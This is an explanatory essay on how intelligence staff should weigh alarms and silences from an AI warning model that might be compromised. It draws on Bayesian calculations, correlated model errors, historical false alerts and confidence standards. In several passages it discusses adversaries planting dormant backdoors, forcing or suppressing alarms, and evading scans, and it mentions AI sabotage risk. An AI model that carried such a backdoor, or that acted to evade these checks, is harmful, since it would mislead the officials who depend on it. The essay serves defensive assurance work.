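Suppose the model flags single reports and also reviews each month's reports together, raising an alarm if they suggest that the neighbour is preparing to attack. In tests on past cases, it raised an alarm in 90% of the months when an attack was coming and in 2% of other months. Before seeing the model's result, the analysts put the chance of an attack at 5%.

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% chance is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies these odds by

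P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack) = 0.9/0.02 = 45

The odds become 45 to 19, a probability of about 70%. This is below 90% because attacks, like compromised models, are rare, so a substantial share of alarms are false.

Now let c be the chance that an adversary controls the model and forces an alarm, whether or not an attack is coming. A third country might want to provoke a war, or the neighbour might want the ministry to mobilise for nothing until ministers stop listening. With probability c an alarm is certain, and otherwise the model behaves as it did in the tests. The multiplier is then

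[(1 − c) × 0.9 + c] / [(1 − c) × 0.02 + c]

| Chance of a forced alarm, c | Multiplier | Probability of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 69% |
| 1% | 30 | 61% |
| 10% | 7.7 | 29% |

A 1-in-1,000 chance that the alarm was forced barely changes the probability of an attack, but a 1-in-10 chance lowers it from more likely than not to 29%. That is still nearly six times the analysts' starting figure and high enough to worry a minister.

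The chance of a forced alarm, c, is smaller than the staff's scan-based estimate of the chance of compromise, because an adversary who controls the model may prefer to suppress alarms or may never use that control. If the staff estimates a 2% to 6% chance of compromise and thinks a third of such adversaries would force an alarm, c is between about 0.7% and 2%.

An alarm also raises the probability that the model has been tampered with. If c is 10%, then over 1,000 months the adversary forces 100 alarms and the model raises about 58 of its own, 41 of them correct. So 100 of the roughly 158 alarms, or 63%, are forced. Staff who receive an alarm should therefore assign some people to check the border and others to check the model.

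### The 1/c limit

The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom can't be less than c, because forced alarms occur even when there is no attack. The multiplier therefore can't exceed 1/c, however accurate the model is. A model that caught every attack and never raised a false alarm of its own would reach that limit.

If c, the chance of a forced alarm, is 10%, an alarm can multiply the odds of an attack by at most 10. Even a perfect model's alarm could then raise a 5% chance of attack only to about 34%. To raise the same 5% to 90%, an alarm would have to multiply the odds by 171, so c would have to be below 0.6%.

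This affects how the ministry should spend its money. Suppose the supplier offers a new version with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 2%. If c is 1%, the multiplier rises from 30 to 75, which may be worth paying for. If c is 10%, it rises only from 7.7 to 8.9. In that case, the ministry would do better to protect the model from tampering or pay for evidence that doesn't come from the model.

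### When the model stays silent

In most months the model raises no alarm, which somewhat reassures the minister. An uncompromised model stays silent in 10% of months before an attack and in 98% of other months. Its silence therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.1/0.98, or about 0.1, and lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.5%.

Let s be the chance that an adversary controls the model and suppresses its alarm. Silence then multiplies the odds by

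[(1 − s) × 0.1 + s] / [(1 − s) × 0.98 + s]

At 1%, the probability of attack after silence is 0.6%, and at 10% it is 1.0%. Silence is also limited as evidence, since it can divide the odds of attack by at most 1/s.

These figures look mild because, even without tampering, the lack of a warning from a model that misses one attack in ten is not very strong evidence. But they depend on the assumption that tampering is as likely in a peaceful month as in the month before a war.

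### An adversary who chooses the day

The state planning the attack has the strongest reason to silence the model, and it has that reason just before it attacks. The chance of suppression therefore needs two values, s₁ if an attack is coming and s₀ if it isn't:

[(1 − s₁) × 0.1 + s₁] / [(1 − s₀) × 0.98 + s₀]

The bottom of this fraction always lies between 0.98 and 1, so s₀ hardly matters. Almost everything depends on s₁.

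Suppose the neighbour silences the model before half of its own attacks, and somebody silences it in 1% of peaceful months. Since attacks are rare, the average chance that the model has been silenced is only about 3.5%. A staff that used this average would conclude that silence lowers the probability of attack from 5% to 0.7%. The correct figure is 2.9%, about four times as high, because silence divides the odds of attack by only 1.8.

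The staff should ask counter-intelligence officers how likely it is that the neighbour, if it were about to attack, would have silenced the model, rather than how likely it is that somebody has compromised the model. The answer depends on how skilled the neighbour is and how much it knows about the model, and it could be high even if tampering is rare.

Alarms from the same model keep much of their value, because the neighbour would want the model to stay silent. If the neighbour would silence it half the time and nobody forces alarms, an alarm still multiplies the odds of an attack by about 23 and raises the probability from 5% to 54%. A minister can therefore reasonably act on an alarm from a model whose silence is worth very little. An alarm is weaker evidence if somebody might force one when no attack is coming.

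Proof that someone is suppressing the model's alarms this month would multiply the odds of attack by 50 if s₁ is 50% and s₀ is 1%. That is slightly more than an alarm from an uncompromised model would multiply them. Finding a dormant backdoor is much weaker evidence, because a careful state might plant one years ahead in case it ever needed one.

### Why a good record says little about a crisis

A model that has worked well for a year seems to have earned some trust. Whether it has depends on how a compromised model would have behaved in that year. If a compromise would cause a visible error on a share r of days, then n days without one reduce the probability of compromise from c₀ to

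c₀(1 − r)ⁿ / [c₀(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − c₀]

Suppose the initial probability of compromise, c₀, is 10%. A crude compromise that caused errors on 1% of days would very probably have caused at least one within a year, so a year without errors lowers the probability to 0.3%. An adversary who is saving the model for one day would cause no errors before then (r = 0), so the probability stays at 10% however long the record is. A good record may even help the adversary, because ministers will rely on the model more.

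The record on real attacks is also short. If the 90% detection rate comes from 18 successes in 20 past crises, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 68% to 99%, and none of those crises may have involved an adversary who had studied this model. The staff can estimate how often the model makes ordinary mistakes from the long record of routine months, but it needs other evidence to estimate how often somebody would deliberately make the model fail.

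### When a second source helps

Hughes and colleagues found that the officials they studied were more willing to trust AI-derived intelligence when sources that didn't use AI supported it. This greater trust is mathematically justified if the sources are independent.

Two sources are independent if, once we know whether an attack is coming, one source's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's. Independent sources may still agree most of the time, because both respond to the same events, but an error by one must not make an error by the other more likely. If this holds both when an attack is coming and when none is, the staff can multiply the two sources' multipliers together.

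Suppose satellite pictures show armoured columns near the border in 80% of months before an attack and in 5% of other months. Seeing columns then multiplies the odds of attack by 16. If c is 10%, the model's alarm multiplies them by 7.7. Together they multiply the odds by about 123, which raises the probability of attack from 5% to 87%. No alarm from this model could have justified a probability nearly that high on its own. If the model raises the alarm but the pictures show no columns, the probability is 8%. The neighbour could still park decoys at the border, but it would have to do so separately from whatever it did to the model.

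Now suppose that the second source is another model, just as accurate, and that both raise an alarm. If the models' ordinary mistakes are unrelated and different adversaries would have to compromise them, with a 10% chance each, the probability of attack is 76%. But if both come from one supplier and a single adversary would control both or neither, the multiplier is

[0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1] / [0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1] ≈ 8.3

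The probability is then 30%, against 29% with one model. The second alarm has added almost nothing.

Adding more models of this kind can weaken the evidence. If ten of them all raise an alarm, the multiplier falls to about 4 and the probability to 18%, because unanimity may indicate tampering. Ten uncompromised models that each catch 90% of attacks would all catch the same one only 35% of the time, whereas ten compromised models would always agree.

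In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. In their example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but in a biased line-up 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

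### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers have long hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, teams write versions of the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely be wrong at once.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a problem similar to the warning staff's. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared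 the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight failed together. Programs from different universities failed on the same cases, so a common teacher doesn't explain the shared failures. The students made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard. Four of them, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers.

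Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had cautioned that it covered a single small program, and it concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had used the wrong circle in a geometry problem, and this error appeared in different programming languages and in products from different companies.

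Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, because the other two members could outvote one bad program. Voting couldn't correct an error that two of the three shared. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but a staff that calculated its benefit by multiplying failure rates would greatly overestimate it.

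### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so using better models won't necessarily reduce shared errors.

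Models with a common origin agreed even more often when both were wrong. Meta built one of its models, which can read images, on a text model related to another model in the study. When the image-reading model and that other model were both wrong, they agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A ministry that buys models from two companies can't assume from the names that the models are separate.

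A formula from survey statistics shows what this costs. If k sources have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

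By the same formula, two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.05 independent models. Two models fine-tuned from one base could easily be that correlated, because they start with the same weights and so have the same gaps and errors. They would also share any backdoor in the base that survived fine-tuning. If the warning staff checked its model against another version of the same base, the second model would add little independent evidence.

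Models from different families do better, but not by as much as one might hope. For two models that make a certain kind of error at rates p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both make it at once as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two warning models, neither of which has been tampered with, each raise false alarms in 2% of peaceful months. If their errors were independent, both would raise false alarms in 0.04% of those months. One of the researchers' methods found a correlation of 0.26 between models of different families. At that correlation, both would raise false alarms in 0.55% of peaceful months, about 14 times as often. If the models' misses are equally correlated, the second alarm multiplies the odds of attack by a further 3.4, compared with 45 if the errors were independent.

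With that method, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing the second model from a different family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. So for catching ordinary mistakes, the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it. The ministry should still buy its second model from a different supplier to guard against tampering, because an intruder at one supplier doesn't automatically control the other's model.

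Checking models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations implied. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but the gap also appeared in other tests.

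A majority vote is not the best way to combine models either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Nobody could have known in advance which model would be right, but the warning staff's analysts can read the evidence themselves. If one model in three raises an alarm, an analyst should read the reports behind it before the staff dismisses it by majority vote.

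The staff can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one had to be true. The staff could similarly ask each model, in separate sessions, whether fuel deliveries to the border have risen since last year and whether they have not. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one, and two models that both do this share an error. But a model that consistently affirms the false statement and rejects the true one passes this check, and an attacker would presumably aim for that consistency.

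Testing can't easily establish independence either. To be 95% confident that two models raise false alarms together in less than 0.04% of peaceful months, the staff would need about 7,500 such months without a joint false alarm, or 625 years. They could simulate the months, but would learn only about the errors the simulation contained. Butler and Finelli at NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The case for independence has to come mainly from how the sources work and who can reach them.

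### The false warnings at NORAD

A false alarm in the American missile warning system shows the value of a well-chosen second source. On 9 November 1979, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a massive Soviet launch. Officials woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he was about to call the president when he learned that the warning was false. GAO, the congressional audit agency, later explained that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system.

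The better-documented failures came the next summer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to the president, counted three false warnings in two weeks and traced them all to one component. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the most serious one to the Senate. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

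The officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the warning was false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. Those messages normally contained zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly replacing some of them with twos.

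The sensors were a good check because the satellites and the main submarine-warning radar sent data directly to all four command posts, without passing it through the faulty chip. The satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and the radars detected an object in flight, so a fault that caused a false reading in one would be unlikely to cause one in the other. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis, so the other posts had no separate line to check for those radars.

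An adversary would have been harder to catch than a broken chip. Someone who controlled NORAD's messages could have shown every post the same plausible attack, which would have removed two of the officers' three reasons for doubt and left only the sensors. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. An adversary might send such data on purpose so that the officers would dismiss the real warning that followed.

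Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The warning staff could adopt the same rule, but a few important sources, such as satellite pictures and its own border posts, would have to reach analysts without passing through the model, its search tool or the database they share. The check isn't independent if analysts look at a satellite picture only when the model recommends it.

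### Curveball

Several reports can also look like independent confirmation when they aren't. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the United States, where the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports based on it. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited an eyewitness and three further sources. The United States invaded Iraq the next month and found no such laboratories. In 2011, the engineer admitted he had made the story up.

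A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the American intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from Curveball. In May 2002, defence intelligence officials had judged one of the supporting sources, an Iraqi major, to be a fabricator, but others still used his claims despite the warning. Another supporting source later withdrew his account.

The 1/c limit also applies to a human source such as Curveball, even though there is no sign that a foreign state sent him. If there was a 10% chance that he had invented the whole story, his reports could not have multiplied the odds by more than 10, however many he gave. The reports were consistent with one another because they all came from him.

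Analysts could check his account against satellite pictures, which showed a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out of one site. Some supposed that Iraq had built the wall to deceive them. That was possible, but someone who explains away every conflicting observation this way is no longer using the second source as a check. Before looking at the pictures, the analysts could have written down what they would conclude if the site didn't match his description.

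The warning staff could repeat this mistake with models. Suppose an allied service sends a warning that matches the alarm from the staff's own model. The ally may have used a model built on the same base model, or both models may have processed the same message from the neighbour. The staff should trace each warning back to the original observation and to the model that processed it. If the two warnings share an origin, the staff should count them as one. If the ally won't say where its warning came from, the staff shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation.

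## What a justified statement of confidence contains

A minister who receives a probability also needs to know what evidence it rests on. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, part of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 final report to the US president and Congress, argued that agencies should develop and use AI only with "justified confidence". The commission, an advisory body, took the phrase from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds the more people depend on a system. An official who uses a model to tidy emails needs very little evidence that it works, because a mistake wastes a minute, but a commander who relies on one to help choose 340 targets a day needs far more.

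Confidence is justified by adequate grounds, not by how strongly it is felt or whether the judgement turns out right. The analysts who believed Curveball felt confident, but nearly all their evidence came from one man. The officers on duty during the missile warning of June 1980 had adequate grounds for calling it false, because they checked it against satellites and radars that the faulty chip couldn't affect. An officer who ignored the warning because he was tired would also have been right, but only by luck. A justified judgement can also turn out wrong. If staff with good grounds give ten separate attacks a 70% chance each, about three won't happen.

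A useful statement of confidence has to set out its grounds, because the minister has to decide before finding out whether the staff is right. How sure the staff feels is poor evidence, since, as the commission points out, people trust machines too much in some circumstances and too little in others.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose the staff tells the minister, "Our AI is reliable, and it has warned of an attack." That sentence combines three claims: nobody has compromised the model, its alarm is correct, and the staff's judgement about an attack is sound. Any of these can be true while the others are false. An uncompromised model still raises false alarms in 2% of peaceful months, and a compromised one may be right every day until a crisis. The model may also correctly report fuel deliveries to the border while the staff wrongly concludes that an attack is coming because it forgot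 the neighbour's annual exercise.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a sign that the system is intact, such as a matching hash, doesn't show that an analyst has interpreted a fuel delivery correctly. Engineers and counter-intelligence officers use hashes, scans and access records to look for tampering. An analyst checks an output against the original report. Colleagues test the analyst's judgement by looking for other explanations and for sources that never passed through the model.

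Stating the claims separately also limits the damage if one proves false. If the engineers find that somebody has changed the model's file, the staff must immediately stop telling the minister that the model is sound. They needn't withdraw the report of fuel deliveries, because an analyst has read the original. But they should ask which other reports the model left out.

### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

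The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, already sets rules for how they state judgements. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of these rules and usually called Directive 203, separates two kinds of uncertainty: likelihood, which is how probable an event is, and analytic confidence, which is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate of that probability are.

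Analysts express likelihood with one of seven terms, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence has no such scale, though agencies usually express it as high, moderate or low. ODNI lists what confidence may rest on, including the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic.

Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried minister could take "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is likely. It is clearer to write, "An attack is unlikely. Our confidence in that judgement is low, because we have only one source."

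One rule in Directive 203 applies directly to a model that might be compromised, although the directive doesn't mention AI. When a judgement depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the evidence, analysts should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. A staff that relies on the warning model's alarm assumes that nobody forced the alarm. Under this rule, the staff should already be telling the minister how its judgement would change if the model were compromised.

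ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. That rules out "we cannot be certain" as an answer to the minister.

### The British yardstick and the Butler Review

Britain's rules are similar but not identical. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) is the office responsible for analytical standards across the British agencies. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a Probability Yardstick, also with seven terms.

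| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
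| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its terms. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, says they are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy, but they leave an analyst who thinks the chance is 52% with no term for it. Allies can also misread each other, because an event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A staff that receives an allied warning should therefore ask which scale the ally used.

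British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low after scoring it in three categories: the information it rests on, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. This explanation is more useful to a minister than the rating, because "low" could mean that the staff has one poor source or that it has ten good ones on a situation that changes hourly, and these problems have different remedies.

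The Iraq war did much to shape these practices. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues the country's agreed intelligence assessments. The Butler Review, an official inquiry that reported in July 2004, found that the dossier did not make the committee's warnings about the limits of its evidence clear enough. It also concluded that making the committee's authorship public had been a mistake, because the committee's authority meant that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear".

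By convention, the committee's own papers gave a single best judgement without a degree of confidence, and they conveyed doubt through small differences in wording. A busy reader could easily miss the difference between "the intelligence indicates" and "the intelligence shows". Some key judgements also left out qualifications that appeared later in the text.

Butler recommended stating significant limitations next to the key judgements. The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) describes the government's response. Each JIC assessment gained an "Assessment Base" box describing the extent and depth of the information behind it. The chairman would record any dissent on the front of the paper, a new team would challenge drafts, and a new professional head of analysis would advise on methods. Defence Intelligence had developed a version of the yardstick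 separately in the early 2000s, so Butler's criticism probably influenced the practice of explaining confidence more than the scale of likelihood.

The fault that Butler found could easily recur with a warning model. The engineers' report might take 12 pages to explain that the scanner can't detect some kinds of backdoor, while the minister's page contains only the words "scanned and cleared". To avoid this, the staff should put the most important limitation beside the judgement it affects, even if that leaves room for fewer findings.

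### An undefined word

American agencies have found confidence much harder to standardise than likelihood. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, traced the problem up to April 2019 in a paper that ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request. The 2007 version of Directive 203 told analysts to give their level of confidence but didn't define it. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but disagreed about what each rating required. They all emphasised source quality most. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception.

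Senior readers complained that they couldn't tell what the ratings meant. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the president's daily brief give probability and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 directive included his rule. According to the researchers, the confusion continued. Agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default.

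A minister learns very little from a rating that most judgements receive. The researchers suggested improving the guidance, making the ratings more rigorous, replacing them or doing nothing. For a staff that uses an AI model, the practical answer is to treat the rating as a heading and put the effort into explaining the reasons that follow it.

The researchers also explain that likelihood and confidence are distinct but hard to separate, because the same evidence affects both. In their example, an analyst writes that one imaginary country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that confidence in this judgement is low. They call this nonsensical, because an analyst with such weak evidence should not be almost certain.

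The staff could easily count doubt about tampering twice, or leave it out of either the likelihood or the confidence rating. One workable rule is to include in the likelihood whatever the staff can estimate, and to use the confidence rating to tell the minister how far the likelihood might move if that estimate is wrong. PHIA supports this use of the confidence rating, since it treats confidence partly as a guide to how susceptible a judgement is to change.

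The figures for the model's alarm illustrate the rule. If there is a 1% chance that somebody forced the alarm, the probability of an attack is 61%, which both countries call "likely". If the chance is 10%, the probability falls to 29%, which both call "unlikely". A staff with good reasons for putting the chance near 1% could write "likely" and claim moderate confidence, but one that can't tell 1% from 10% should claim only low confidence, whichever term it uses.

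### Which rules apply now

Directive 203 is still in force, with technical amendments, including one from December 2022. *Intelligence Community Directives*, ODNI's public list of current rules, includes it but also notes that all the community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. An official should therefore check the list before citing the directive. The British yardstick and confidence ratings are the versions PHIA published in March 2025.

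Neither country's standards were written with AI models in mind. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, notes that Directive 203 doesn't explicitly discuss the role of technology in analysis and argues for updating it. McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, wants an AI tool to cite its source documents so that analysts can repeat its findings, and to distinguish a report's contents from the tool's own description of them. For example, if a surveillance team saw a suspect drive through several stop lights, the tool should report that detail, which an analyst can check against the original report, and not only that the suspect drove "evasively".

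Newer American rules address part of the problem. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, requires agencies to design AI so that analysts can still meet Directive 203 where it applies. Agencies must track where each model came from throughout its life, keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance, and make it possible to audit. People who receive intelligence data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told so, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. This partly answers Hughes and colleagues' question about when the use of AI no longer needs a mention, but "substantially influenced" is open to interpretation. It's unclear, for example, whether the term covers the model that picked the rail yard report out of 5,000, which wrote none of the minister's page but may be the reason the page mentions the rail yard.

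A separate US standard from December 2024 covers how analysts should cite AI-generated material, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the rules should also cover the data given to a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. All of this would help a later investigator. But an analyst can't choose between "moderate" and "low" confidence just by knowing a model's supplier or following Directive 505's tracking rules. The staff needs its own method for getting from this information to a confidence level.

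### An assurance case for the warning model

Engineers who have to show that a nuclear plant or an aircraft is safe often write an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. They break the main claim into smaller claims that people can check, and give evidence for each. They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons the evidence might not support the claim, and record how much doubt remains after dealing with them.

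Suppose the staff wants to claim that, for the next three months, it can use the model to decide which reports analysts read first. A short case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the model since the ministry approved it | The file's hash matches the recorded one | The hash doesn't cover the search tool | Small, if engineers check the tool separately |
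| The contractor trained it only on the listed reports | The ministry repeated the fine-tuning and got the same weights | The neighbour may have planted messages in those reports | Moderate, until analysts examine the neighbour's messages |
| The supplier's base model has no backdoor the neighbour could use | A scan found nothing | The scanner can't detect some backdoors | Large, because nobody in government has seen the supplier's training data |
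| The model handles ordinary reports well | It made no mistakes on 10,000 old reports | In a crisis, the neighbour can choose new wording | Small on a quiet day, large in a crisis |
| Analysts would notice if it hid important reports | They read 100 of the neighbour's 500 unflagged messages each day | A few hidden reports could escape the sample | About a one in three chance of missing all of five hidden reports |

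The defeaters need different responses. Engineers can deal with the search tool in an afternoon, and analysts can examine the neighbour's messages in a few weeks. But the staff can't yet resolve the defeater about the base model, because another scan of the same kind would add almost nothing and the supplier won't share the training data. The staff can press for access when the contract comes up for renewal. Until then, it has to choose a main claim that would hold even if the base model had a backdoor.

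The evidence only just supports the claim about reading order. If the model has a backdoor, analysts will read some reports in the wrong order, but they will still read a sample of the rest and have satellite pictures. The same evidence would not support a claim that the minister need not worry when the model flags nothing. For that use, a backdoor in the base model could be disastrous, and a daily sample that misses five hidden reports one time in three is not enough protection. An assurance case is therefore specific to a use as well as a system. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence similarly wanted agencies to document the task for which they had tested a system, and to retest it before using it in a different setting.

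People can also write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that those who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People can easily make the same assumption about a warning model that has performed well for a year. The staff should give the search for defeaters to people who didn't build or buy the model, and should be suspicious if those people find none.

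### Whether the confidence should carry a number

The staff could try to express its doubts, which differ in size, as numbers. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Critics cited in the National Intelligence University paper similarly object that confidence levels are a statistical tool that doesn't suit this kind of analysis. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for how likely a judgement was to be valid and letters for confidence in the sources. It dropped the experiment, though some of its later papers still gave chances out of ten.

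The objection is a good one for compromise, because nobody knows how often AI systems are compromised. If the staff writes that there is a 0.2% chance of a backdoor, the minister may see the number without being told that it is based on guesswork.

However, words work worst for small probabilities, and most estimates of compromise are small. After a clean scan, the risk might be 0.02% or 2.3%, depending on the prior. Both are a "remote chance" on the British scale, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. The difference matters because, if all intruders used their control of the system to force an alarm, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack to about 70% at the lower risk but only 53% at the higher one.

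Numbers also let the staff check its own record. If it keeps the figure behind each judgement, it can find out after a few years whether the events it rated at 60% happened about 60% of the time. It can't do this as well with a term that covers everything from 55% to 75%.

The best compromise is to express different quantities in different ways. The staff should report measured quantities, such as the number of test reports or a scanner's false-alarm rate, as numbers. It should give the minister the standard term for the likelihood of an attack, along with the range that term covers, and keep the exact figure in its files. It should give the chance of tampering as a range and name whoever estimated it. It should not attach a percentage to analytic confidence, because "we are 80% confident that an attack is likely" sounds like an 80% chance of attack. It can give the reasons for its confidence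 instead.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk report

AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind about their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic released its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk that the models it had in use that summer would act on harmful goals of their own in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but disagreed with some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

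Some of what Anthropic did is worth copying. It named the models and the period, specified the kind of harm and admitted that some risk remained. It also published the outside review, so readers could see which steps an informed critic found weak. A ministry could learn more from those criticisms than from the points the reviewer agreed with, because the criticisms show where to ask the supplier for better evidence.

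But a ministry couldn't use such a report as its own assurance case. The report addresses whether a model might have developed harmful goals by itself, while the ministry needs to know whether a foreign state has tampered with the model. It can't cover the contractor's fine-tuning, the ministry's template or the search tool. An outside reviewer also depends on the developer for many of the facts, since the developer holds the weights, training data and records.

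"Very low" has no agreed range either. A reader might take a "very low" chance of catastrophe to mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Both count as a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, but most people would want to know which it was before accepting the risk.

### A bad statement and a good one

Suppose the warning model raises its alarm on a Monday, and the minister asks whether the system can be trusted. A hurried official might answer:

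> The model was tested and is secure.

The official could defend every word of this answer, and it would still mislead. It leaves out who tested the model, when, and for what. "Secure" might mean that nobody has stolen the weights, that nobody has altered them, or that the network hasn't failed. The minister will probably take the official's claim about the system as a claim about the attack. And because the answer has no date or conditions, nothing in it would ever need correcting.

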